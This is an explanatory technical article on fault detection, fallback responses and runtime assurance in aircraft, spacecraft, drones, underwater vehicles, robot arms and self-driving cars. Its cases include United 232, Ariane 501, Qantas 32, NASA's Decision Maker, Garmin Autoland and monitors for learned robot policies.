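A pitch demand of 10 with no roll normally moves each stabilator 5 degrees. If the left stabilator freezes at zero, the right one must move 10 degrees, and the ailerons must move 5 degrees to cancel the resulting roll. If every surface can move 20 degrees, the largest possible pitch demand falls from 40 to 20, and meeting that demand uses half the aileron travel. The aircraft can still manoeuvre, but it can't pull up hard and roll freely at the same time.

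The new calculation depends on the diagnosis. If the computer diagnoses the left stabilator as frozen at 0 degrees when it actually froze at −4, the same commands produce a pitch of 6 instead of 10 and an unwanted roll of −2. An adaptive controller can correct this without knowing where the surface stuck, but it may drift or oscillate.

### Flying on the engines alone

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people on board, broke apart in cruise. According to *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a summary by US accident investigators at the NTSB, the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. Aero Corner's *United Airlines Flight 232* describes how Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor, knelt between the pilots for 44 minutes and worked the throttles of the two wing engines. The aircraft reached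 Sioux City, where its right wing struck the runway and it cartwheeled and burned, but 184 people survived.

More thrust on one side turns an aircraft, and more thrust on both sides makes it climb. If each engine is a distance $\ell$ from the centre line and produces thrust $T_L$ or $T_R$, then

$$T = T_L + T_R, \qquad N = \ell\,(T_L - T_R)$$

where $T$ is the total thrust and $N$ is the turning moment. The two levers therefore have to do both jobs. Suppose each engine can produce up to 150 kilonewtons. At a total of 200, the crew can set 150 on one side and 50 on the other, a difference of 100. At a total of 280, the most they can manage is 150 and 130, a difference of 20. An aircraft that needs nearly all its thrust to stay up has very little left for steering.

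Timing is harder still. An aircraft without pitch control tends to swap height for speed and back again in a slow oscillation called the phugoid, whose period is roughly

$$P \approx \sqrt{2}\,\pi\,\frac{v}{g}$$

At 110 m/s this is about 50 seconds. Jet engines take several seconds to respond, and the flight path takes longer, so if a pilot adds thrust while the aircraft is sinking, the extra thrust may take effect during the next climb and exaggerate it.

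A computer can make small, well-timed corrections continuously. NASA tested this by landing an F-15 in 1993 and an MD-11 airliner in 1995 using computer-controlled engine thrust. These landings show that the remaining controls can be enough to land an aircraft if software uses them well. Unlike United 232, though, these aircraft were undamaged and their test pilots had normal controls in reserve, which made the landings easier.

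### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a state in which losing its function does no harm. A fail-operational system keeps performing the function after the fault, though perhaps less well. A lift can be fail-safe because it can grip its rails and stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its essential flight controls have to be fail-operational.

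A spacecraft may need both kinds of design on the same mission. Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues explain in *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft* that spacecraft have limited computing power, so designers usually have them enter a safe mode after a failure and wait for commands. Typically the spacecraft turns its solar panels to the Sun and switches off its instruments. On the way to Mars, the mission may lose only a few days of observations as a result.

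Shutting down the engine after a fault during a landing burn would destroy the spacecraft. If a lander is 1,000 metres above Mars and descending at 80 m/s when its engine shuts down, it hits the ground about ten seconds later (neglecting drag from the thin air). Watson, Johnson and Trevino write in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles* that the wait for a reply from Earth can be up to 41 minutes, so the lander has to deal with the fault itself and keep its engine running.

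Spare channels let a system keep operating after a fault, but how it uses them matters as much as how many it has. The next table assumes that each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the landing and that the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | After the first failure | Chance of losing the function |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Output is wrong or missing | 1 in 10,000 |
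| Two channels, compared | Both shut down, since neither is known to be right | 2 in 10,000 |
| Three channels, voting | The other two continue | 3 in 100 million |
| Two channels, each able to detect its own failure | The other takes over | 1 in 100 million |

Comparing two channels makes a loss of function twice as likely as with one. This trade-off suits a machine that can stop safely, but not a lander. The arrangement in the last row looks best, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently, and Ariane 5 used that arrangement.

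### Choosing a response

Drone autopilots often have a fixed response to each fault, such as returning home, circling or landing immediately. Fixed responses are easy to verify, but the best response depends on what else has failed and where the drone is. For example, landing immediately is a poor choice over a lake.

Saxena and colleagues instead treat the choice as an optimisation. The system looks for the actions that reach the desired state "with a minimal cost and a highest probability of success". These two aims can conflict. Suppose a drone with a weak battery has a 2 per cent chance of crashing if it finishes its survey and a 0.1 per cent chance if it lands now. If losing the survey costs 1 unit and a crash costs 100, the expected costs are

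$$0.02 \times 100 = 2 \quad \text{for continuing}, \qquad 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.1 \quad \text{for landing}$$

so the drone should land. If a crash cost only 20 units, the figures would be 0.4 and 1.02, and the drone should continue. Engineers have to supply both the prices and the probabilities, and they rarely know either well.

### NASA's Decision Maker

NASA's Decision Maker, the program that Schumann and colleagues describe, mostly avoids pricing by trying responses in a fixed order, from the least disruptive to the most. It runs every two seconds. The possible responses, with NASA's severity ratings, are:

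| Severity | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fly to the next waypoint as planned |
| 0–2 | Make a manoeuvre that helps to diagnose the fault |
| 1 | Reconfigure, for example by switching to a spare battery |
| 1 | Skip a waypoint |
| 2 | Divert to an emergency landing site |
| 3 | Land at the nearest safe point |
| 4 | Release the parachute |

The program first works out what the aircraft can still do. For example, if the LIDAR (a laser sensor used here to measure height) breaks, the aircraft must stay at least 30 feet above the ground because the other altimeters are less accurate. The program then picks the first response that these limits allow and simulates the next stretch of flight, including battery drain. If the result is safe, it repeats the process from the new position until the simulated aircraft has landed. If not, it goes back and tries the next response.

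Limits late in a plan can rule out earlier choices. Suppose an aircraft without power glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends, and the emergency runway is 5 kilometres beyond the next waypoint. The aircraft has to pass that waypoint at least 500 metres above the runway. The program works backward from this requirement to calculate the height needed at the present position, and rejects the plan if the aircraft is too low.

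NASA tested Decision Maker on a DJI S1000+, an eight-rotor drone, at its Ames Research Center. It was surveying a field from about 4 metres above the ground, in a scenario with two other drones that had their own reserved airspace. About two minutes into the flight, the ground station injected a fault into a simulated LIDAR. The altitude readings then disagreed, and the faulty source could have been the LIDAR, the barometric altimeter or GPS.

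Decision Maker ordered the drone to climb 4 metres. The barometer and GPS showed the climb and the LIDAR did not, which identified the LIDAR as the faulty sensor. Decision Maker moved the drone to find out which sensor had failed, whereas Livingstone's engine switch worked whichever part had failed. The manoeuvre itself has to be safe, so the model allows it only at certain waypoints and not, for example, under a bridge. The test can also miss faults, because a LIDAR that always read 3 metres too high would still have shown the full 4-metre climb.

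The survey needed a working LIDAR, there was no spare, and the flight plan allowed no shortcuts. Decision Maker therefore searched for a landing site. It rejected the first site because the drone would have had to cross a fence, which required precise height readings. Every route to the second site passed through another drone's airspace. It found an acceptable route to the third, and the drone flew there. A safety pilot handled the take-off and the final landing.

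The flight demonstrated the whole chain from detection to diversion, but for only one fault, which the team had planned. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that it did not exercise most of the program's advanced features. They also class Decision Maker itself as safety-critical and leave its verification to future work.

The fixed order also has a weakness. Any response that passes the safety check is chosen over every response below it on the list. If the check accepts any battery charge above zero, a plan that ends with 1 per cent left will be chosen over an immediate landing with 40 per cent left. The designer can require a larger reserve, but setting it again means deciding how much risk the mission is worth.

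### When two monitors want different things

A vehicle with several monitors can receive conflicting commands. For example, if a drone's engine stops near the edge of its permitted area, one monitor might command a glide to an empty field outside the boundary while the geofence monitor commands a turn back. The only open ground inside the boundary is a crowded car park.

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which grew out of the work on Auto GCAS, handles such conflicts with a component called the Moral Compass. Hook and Skoog describe the system in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. It has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, obstacles, airspace boundaries and forced landings. A monitor that detects a coming violation requests a manoeuvre and attaches a consequence, and the Moral Compass grants the request with the highest consequence. Its rules set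 out when human life takes priority over the vehicle and safety over the mission. In the example, the Moral Compass would choose the field, because leaving the permitted area matters less than hitting people.

Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one "mother of all" monitor because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. EVAA has a second switch for when the system's own data become unreliable, so that the monitors can still work in an emergency. NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project* describes the wider aim of taking safety-critical functions out of the adaptive part of the system so that developers can certify the adaptive part to a lower level.

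Ranking by consequence alone cannot resolve every conflict between monitors. If one monitor calls for a climb to avoid a hill and another calls for a descent to avoid an airliner, lives are at stake either way, and the ranking cannot be used to choose between them. It would also put a one-in-a-million risk to a person ahead of the near-certain loss of the aircraft. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents* describes the Moral Compass as also weighing the odds. That is more sensible, but the decision then depends on probabilities that someone has to estimate.

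The evidence for EVAA comes largely from simulation. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) describes how the Covid-19 lockdowns forced the team to move from flight tests to linked simulators. When Norris and Warwick reported on the final simulator tests in *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft*, NASA was planning to fly the system on two HQ-90 drones.

### The first emergency Autoland

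Garmin's Autoland treats pilot incapacitation as a fault. A passenger can engage the system by pressing a button, or it can engage automatically. It then chooses an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands the aircraft. The people on board do not reach their planned destination, but they avoid a crash caused by having nobody at the controls.

The system first used these abilities from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. FlightGlobal reports that a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically because of the low cabin pressure, flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it.

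Both pilots were conscious throughout. The operator's statement, quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, explains that the pilots chose to leave the system in control and were ready to take over. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the pressure had dropped. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency functions, which meant the pilots had to either keep the whole automatic response or cancel it.

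Meanwhile, the system was announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. It had correctly detected low cabin pressure and, as designed, reported that the pilot was incapacitated, which was false. The mistake did no harm here, though controllers and rescuers were preparing for the wrong emergency.

According to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, and the King Air landing was still its only recorded real-world activation. We can infer very little about the failure rate from one success, so most of the evidence for the system must come from its certification tests. The King Air also had working engines and controls, so the landing provides little evidence of how Autoland would perform in a damaged aircraft.

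### Ariane 501, 4 June 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because of its response to a harmless software error. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's orientation and movement. If the active unit failed, the main computer was to switch to the other.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to a routine that aligned the inertial reference units before lift-off. The routine had no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off to meet a requirement from Ariane 4. One of its results depended on horizontal speed, which rose much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The software tried to convert this result to a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767, and the conversion raised an exception, a signal that an operation has failed.

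The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an error. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but nobody had checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory.

The specification required a unit to report any exception, save the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit did so about 37 seconds into the flight. The active unit did the same within 72 milliseconds, in the next data cycle, and began sending diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted these data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, air loads tore off the boosters, and the rocket destroyed itself.

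The hardware in both inertial units was working. The designers had planned only for random hardware failures, for which it makes sense to shut down one unit and use the other. Units running identical software tend to fail together, so the one-in-100-million figure in the earlier table does not apply to software errors.

The timing itself was strong evidence against a hardware fault. If a unit fails at random once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it will do so within a given 72 milliseconds is

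$$10^{-4} \times \frac{0.072}{3600} = 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or 2 in a billion. But each unit followed its own shutdown rule, and the rule did not take account of whether the other unit was still working.

The board suggested that the units could have continued to provide their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. That would have worked here, since the failed calculation no longer mattered. But it would be a poor general rule for handling exceptions, because a unit with a broken processor might send plausible but wrong data while a healthy standby went unused. A better rule would be to shut down a suspect unit only if another could take over. A plausibility check in the main computer could have rejected the diagnostic data, but once both units had stopped, there was no good data to use instead.

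### Qantas 32, 4 November 2010

Heavy damage can trigger many planned responses at once. An engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) records that the crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely back in Singapore.

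Johann Schumann, in the interview with Muehlhauser, said there were around 400 diagnostic and error messages. Some contradicted each other, and others would have been dangerous to act on. At 15 seconds each, 400 messages would take 100 minutes to work through. The crew could take that long because the aircraft was still controllable, whereas the X-15's pilot had only seconds between the first violent oscillation and the break-up.

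The right response to one fault can be wrong when there is a second. For example, pumping fuel into the lighter wing normally corrects an imbalance, but if that wing's tank is leaking, the transfer pumps fuel overboard. An automatic system that carried out the instruction in each message as it arrived would still make the transfer. Decision Maker simulates each action against all the known faults, so it could reject the transfer, but only if the diagnosis had found the leak.

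## Fault management in ground, underwater and industrial robots

The crew of Qantas 32 had to keep flying while they worked through the aircraft's fault messages. A warehouse robot can usually fail safe by stopping where it is until a technician arrives, but some robots cause new harm by stopping.

A two-legged robot that locks its joints mid-stride topples like a pole. If its centre of mass is one metre above its foot and it leans 2 degrees, it will lean about 23 degrees a second later. It should finish the step or crouch before it shuts down. A self-driving car that stops in a tunnel blocks traffic and may cause a crash behind it, so it should try to reach a safer place first.

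Machine designers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, a category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An arm that lifts boxes by suction needs separate power for its pump, or it will drop the box whenever the motors lose power.

### The gap between a robot and a person

A robot arm working near people has to start stopping early enough. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop before it touches someone. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

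$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose an arm is moving towards a person at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. The sensor does not measure the person's speed, so the designer assumes the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
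| $S_r$ | Distance the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | How far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds | 1.10 m |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.08 m |
| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 2.30 m |

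$C$ is the largest term because a scanner near the floor detects legs but not an outstretched arm. If the robot halves its speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to 1.78 metres. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter stopping time, which gives the person less time to walk. The calculation resembles the takeover distance for a vehicle approaching a wall, except that the obstacle is also moving. The formula does not allow for someone running at 3 m/s, who would cover 1.5 metres in the half-second instead of 0.8.

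ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 the complete installation. The 2025 edition brought the material from ISO/TS 15066 into the standard. A robot that relies on separation for safety must keep at least the protective distance from people and stop if the gap becomes smaller. It may also slow down as someone approaches, which reduces the distance it needs.

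The 2025 edition uses the term "monitored standstill" for what the previous edition called a safety-rated monitored stop. The arm stays still with its motors powered, and a safety function triggers a stop if it detects movement. Keeping the motors powered lets work resume quickly when the person leaves. The safety function has to meet a reliability requirement, as a verified monitor does in run-time assurance. Designers also have to provide a way to free someone whose hand the arm has already pinned against a table, because standing still does not release it.

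### An underwater vehicle with a monitored classifier

For a small underwater vehicle, the nearest equivalent of stopping is usually surfacing. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, simulated a BlueROV2, which has two vertical and four horizontal thrusters. The simulated vehicle surfaces if its battery runs low or a sensor fails, but tries to continue the mission if a horizontal thruster weakens.

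A neural network receives an underwater vehicle's six thruster commands, the six measured rotation speeds and the commanded change of heading. It chooses one of 22 classes, which cover normal operation and degrees of weakness in a single thruster. If the rear right thruster drops to about 65 per cent, the vehicle reduces the rear left one to match, to avoid turning. If a thruster loses more than half its power, the vehicle switches off that thruster and its partner and continues with the other two. If a vertical thruster is weak, the vehicle only gives a warning, because reducing the others to match might leave it without enough thrust to surface.

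A wrong diagnosis would weaken healthy thrusters, so a monitor decides whether to use each classification. A second network turns the readings into a point $v$, in a space where examples of the same class lie close together. If $\mu_y$ is the centre of class $y$, the monitor measures how badly the reading fits that class:

$$\alpha(v, y) = \frac{\lVert v - \mu_y \rVert}{\min_{y' \ne y} \lVert v - \mu_{y'} \rVert}$$

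It then uses conformal prediction to convert this into a p-value, the share of stored calibration examples that fit their own class no better. The classification's "credibility" is the p-value of the chosen class. Its "confidence" is one minus the highest p-value of any other class. The monitor accepts a classification if

$$0.9 \times \text{credibility} - 0.3 \times \text{confidence} > -0.1$$

The minus sign is surprising, because it makes high confidence count against a classification. With a credibility of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95, the reading resembles none of the classes, and the monitor rejects the result. With the same credibility and a confidence of 0.2, another class has a p-value of 0.8, yet the monitor accepts the less plausible class. The team chose the weights by searching for the best results on eight test runs, and such a search can produce a rule that works on those runs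 by chance.

The study used more than 400 simulated runs, 349 of them for training and calibration. On the test missions, which had sharper turns, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 93 per cent to 84 per cent. Stojcsics and colleagues report that the monitor raised recall from 84.05 to 98.37 per cent, but these figures appear to measure different things. The 84.05 per cent is the share of all classifications that were correct. The 98.37 per cent seems to be the share of correct classifications that the monitor accepted, because the other published percentages then add up exactly.

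| Classification | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82.7 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 4.8 | 11.2 |

The monitor rejected one classification in eight, which reduced the error rate among the classifications the vehicle acted on from 16 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. A simpler monitor that required the network's own output probability to exceed 99 per cent rejected 81 per cent of classifications.

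The vehicle failed to finish 27 of 60 missions without any thruster adjustment, but only 6 with the classifier and monitor, which led it to adjust its thrusters an average of 2.4 seconds after a fault. In all six failures, a rear thruster had dropped to 41 per cent. The classifier identified the faulty thruster, but the vehicle could not complete the course in time with half its horizontal thrusters switched off.

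When the monitor rejects a classification, the vehicle treats its thrusters as normal. That is reasonable if the rejected result was a false alarm. But if a fishing net caught two thrusters at once, the readings might match none of the 22 classes, and the vehicle would continue without a warning. The vehicle handles unfamiliar sonar images more cautiously. It slows down and, if the images become even less familiar, stops using them to estimate the position of the pipeline it is following. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a learned component explicitly report an unknown or degraded status so that the rest of the system can respond.

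### Watching a learned robot arm

A robot arm folding a towel can fail in too many ways to list, unlike a thruster, whose faults fall into a few classes. Many such arms now run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks, but in only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones. A monitor that warned of failure early could let the arm stop, back up or ask for help.

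Designers have tried several signals for detecting failure. SAFE reads the model's internal activity, which its developers found to look similar across different failing tasks in simulation. A small network scores each step between zero and one. One version adds up these scores, and because the total rises even during a good attempt, the alarm threshold changes with time. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the movements that the model commands, looking for signs such as hesitation and drift. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines internal activity with a check that successive planned movements agree. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks task-relevant relationships between objects, and *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of a proposed movement before the robot makes it.

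Monitors that use a robot's internal signals can detect a failure before it shows in the scene, but engineers must refit them for each model, as *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) explains. Monitors that watch the robot from outside can work with many models, which can reduce the work a new robot needs.

SAFE also needs failure data. For its real-robot tests, the team collected 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns from successes alone. In its best version, a network learns to turn observations from successful attempts into vectors $Z$ that follow a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce an unusually long vector, so $\lVert Z \rVert^2$ serves as the alarm score.

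The monitor treats anything unfamiliar as a failure. In tests with a new green towel, or with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, some versions flagged almost every attempt, including successful ones. Setting the threshold from successful attempts under the new conditions helped, but the team had to collect those attempts first.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) adds a form of fault isolation. Its method, MIND, separates a robot policy's internal activity into features and names those that reliably match a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker cannot tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too early. MIND reports an early closing decision if the closing feature is active while the near-bowl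 feature is not.

The next table includes results from tests on physical robots. ROC-AUC is the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, and guessing scores 50 per cent. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, an earlier monitor that combines a check on planned movements with a vision-language model that assesses progress.

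| Monitor | Data needed | Detection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Successes and failures | ROC-AUC 0.87 on familiar tasks, 0.64 on new ones | In published examples, after the arm froze or dropped the object |
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | Successes only | Balanced accuracy about 74%, using the best score for each test | On average, before a successful attempt would have ended |
| MIND (Ahmed and colleagues) | Successes and failures | 8 of 11 failures, with 1 false alarm in 8 successes | Median of 2 seconds before the operator stopped the attempt |
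| Sentinel (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*) | Successes and a task description | Over 97% of failures, in simulation and on robots | Movement check alone was slow in tests by Xu and colleagues |

None of these figures comes close to what a safety function for an industrial arm needs. The MIND result is also uncertain because the test was small. Eight detections out of 11 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 94 per cent for the true rate. Sentinel's detection rate is higher, but it means little without the false-alarm rate.

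The sources disagree about how early SAFE warns of failure. In a simulated test, SAFE predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. ActProbe's developers write that SAFE cannot detect a failure until it happens. Part of the disagreement may come from how people mark the moment of failure. SAFE's annotators often waited until the arm had been stuck for a few seconds or had missed several grasps, which makes any alarm look earlier. A prediction after one step may also reflect a difficult starting position more than any error by the arm.

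### A clock as a failure detector

On some tests, a monitor can score better simply by waiting. Many simulators end an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing attempt run until time is up. If every success ends by step 30 and every failure runs to step 38, an alarm at step 31 is always right, even from a monitor with no sensors.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a clock with FIPER, a published failure detector. On the PushT task, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. In a separate test with 816 new attempts, changing only the rule for ending an attempt raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50 to 96.5 per cent.

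A timer is a good way to catch a stuck robot and requires almost no resources, but it cannot warn that a glass is about to fall. When Li and colleagues used a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, the timer never did significantly better than FIPER. They also compared attempts that were still running a quarter of the way through the allowed time, where the timer can do no better than chance. On these, FIPER scored 53 per cent on PushT and between 55 and 67 per cent on three other tasks. This suggests that FIPER gives some early warning on some tasks, though much less than its scores for complete attempts imply.

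They also measured how much a camera-based monitor adds to data about the robot's own position and movements. In 1,248 simulated attempts at two tasks, it improved the ROC-AUC by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 they had set in advance as useful.

To avoid the timing problem, SAFE's developers cut simulated attempts at each task to the length of the shortest and gave all real-robot attempts at a task the same duration, so waiting does not explain the 0.64 on new tasks. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which should have limited the false-alarm rate, but SAFE exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. The developers had set the threshold on familiar tasks and used it on new ones, so the examples did not meet the method's requirement of exchangeability.

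### When a car drives safely and fails its mission

A car can obey every driving-safety limit and still go to the wrong place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, June 2026) describes tests of this problem in a highway simulator, where the car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. Tsai and Hariri injected faults, such as an order to skip a checkpoint, into the car's high-level commands.

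The vehicle-level monitors checked the distance to other cars, the time to a possible collision and the margin to the road edge. One used Simplex, which keeps a simpler controller ready to take over. A separate mission-level monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected a command if the car would break a driving limit or could no longer complete its mission. Each method was tested on the same 108 runs.

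| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed | Takeovers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 41% | 44% | 30 |
| Vehicle safety and mission, looking ahead | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor lacked the mission rules, so its result does not count against Simplex. The monitor that checked only the current state detected 41 per cent of the faults and took control 30 times per run, but the car completed no more missions than one with no monitor, because the monitor often reacted too late to save the mission. Looking only one step ahead also gave poor results, with 52 per cent of missions completed and about 17 takeovers per run.

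Even with the best monitor, 30 missions were left unfinished, although the fallback had taken over in all of them. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which is sensible in an emergency but may not get the car to a checkpoint across the road. As with the underwater vehicle, the system often diagnosed the problem well enough but lacked an adequate response. In 24 of the 30 missions, the car also broke a driving-safety limit, so a mission check does not replace a safety check.

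Engineers have to separate mission goals from safety goals when they choose a response. A delivery van that is about to miss a drop-off should plan another route rather than brake hard in traffic, and a separate monitor should keep it from hitting anything. Some mission rules are also safety rules. A restricted area may exist to save fuel or to protect people repairing the road, and a monitor needs to treat these cases differently. The mission monitor reduced the share of runs that entered a restricted area from 31 to 15 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent might be tolerable if the area is a toll road, but not if people are working there.

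### A robot that checks its own certificate

A regulator approves a robot for particular conditions, and those conditions may change after delivery. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that a robot could check whether it is still within the limits of its approval, which they call self-certification. If the robot detects that it has left the approved conditions, or is about to, it takes a safe action rather than approving itself for the new ones.

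The check needs a safety model, which lists the limits and assumptions behind the approval, and a self model, which describes what the robot's parts can currently do. Suppose a regulator approved a warehouse robot to travel at 1.5 m/s and stop within 0.57 metres, on the assumption that it can brake at 2 m/s². After a spill, the robot measures its braking at only 1 m/s², so stopping from full speed would take about 1.13 metres. At 1 m/s it would need 0.5 metres, which is within the limit. It can continue at that speed if the approval depends on stopping distance, but has to stop and call someone if the approval requires a dry floor.

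Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must report its status to its operator at least once a second. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the rule is

$$\Box\, \Diamond_{\le 1}\ \text{send}(\textit{status}, \textit{operator})$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond_{\le 1}$ means "within one second". The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive:

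$$\text{working} \iff (\text{send} \land \text{receive})$$

The drone then detects that its antenna is damaged, and a monitor reports that the drone cannot send and has therefore broken the rule. This does not follow from the formula, because a damaged antenna might still send and have lost only the ability to receive, a possibility the paper considers a few lines later. A drone that acted on the monitor's report could make an unnecessary emergency landing. It should instead test whether it can still send, look for another radio, and land only if neither works.

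The architecture is a proposal, and its designers report no tests. They expected engineers to write the monitors by hand at first, because safety documents are long and informal. The safety model may also be incomplete, like the list of exceptions for Auto GCAS. For example, if nobody recorded that the warehouse had solid walls, a robot that navigates by laser would have no rule requiring it to stop when the owner installs a glass partition.

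## Verifying the fault-management layer itself

A robot that checks its own certificate relies on software monitors, which can contain mistakes. The switch and the fallback controller in run-time assurance can contain mistakes too. Engineers can leave the primary controller unverified only if they verify the layer around it.

### What engineers still have to prove

The safety argument for Simplex is that if the vehicle is in the safe set at one check, it will still be there at the next. This argument depends on five claims, shown here for the vehicle approaching a wall at 20 m/s.

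| Claim | For the vehicle and the wall |
|---|---|
| The vehicle starts in the safe set | Nobody switches it on too close to the wall to stop |
| The monitor triggers in time | It orders a takeover while at least 50 metres remain |
| The switch works | The brakes obey the fallback and ignore the primary |
| The fallback keeps the vehicle in the safe set | It can stop from every state in which it might take over |
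| The sensor and timing assumptions hold | Distance errors stay within their bounds, and the delay never exceeds 0.3 seconds |

A proof can establish that the trigger and the fallback are correct for a model of the vehicle, but engineers have to measure the real brakes and sensors to check that they match the model.

Many published designs skip the hardest parts. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out that the original work on Simplex and much recent work assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. One reason is that the proof has to cover unlimited time. A common method calculates a region containing every state the vehicle could reach after each step, and stops when a new region lies inside an earlier one. The regions are deliberately slightly too large because exact ones are too complicated to calculate.

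This excess can make a proof fail. Suppose a fallback reduces a drone's height error by 10 per cent every second, and the calculation adds a safety margin of 0.1 metres each second. If the error starts at a limit of 1.5 metres, the calculated error after one second is 1.45 metres, and the proof succeeds. If it starts at a limit of 0.5 metres, the calculated error grows to 0.55 metres and the proof fails, although the real error has shrunk to 0.45 metres.

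Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proven region and enlarge it during operation. When the primary is about to leave the region, the fallback takes over, and the computer tries to prove that the fallback could also have handled the state the primary was about to enter. If it succeeds, the monitor allows that state next time. This reduces unnecessary takeovers, but engineers then have to trust the proof-search program as part of the system.

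### One theorem for any primary controller

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved the Simplex argument in a general form and tried it on an automatic braking system. They used PVS, a theorem prover in which a person directs the proof and the program accepts only logically valid steps. The same team's *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* applies the theorem to uncrewed aircraft.

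They describe the whole system as a hybrid program, which mixes computer decisions with continuous motion:

$$\big((?M;\ \alpha_\tau)\ \cup\ (?\lnot M;\ \beta)\big)^{*}$$

$M$ is the monitor's condition for leaving the primary in control. If $M$ is true, the primary $\alpha_\tau$ may run, with a new check at least every $\tau$ seconds. If $M$ is false, the fallback $\beta$ runs. The star means this can repeat any number of times.

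The primary can be a neural network because $\alpha$ contains no control law. It describes only how the vehicle moves and how fast it can go, and the proof covers every motion within those limits.

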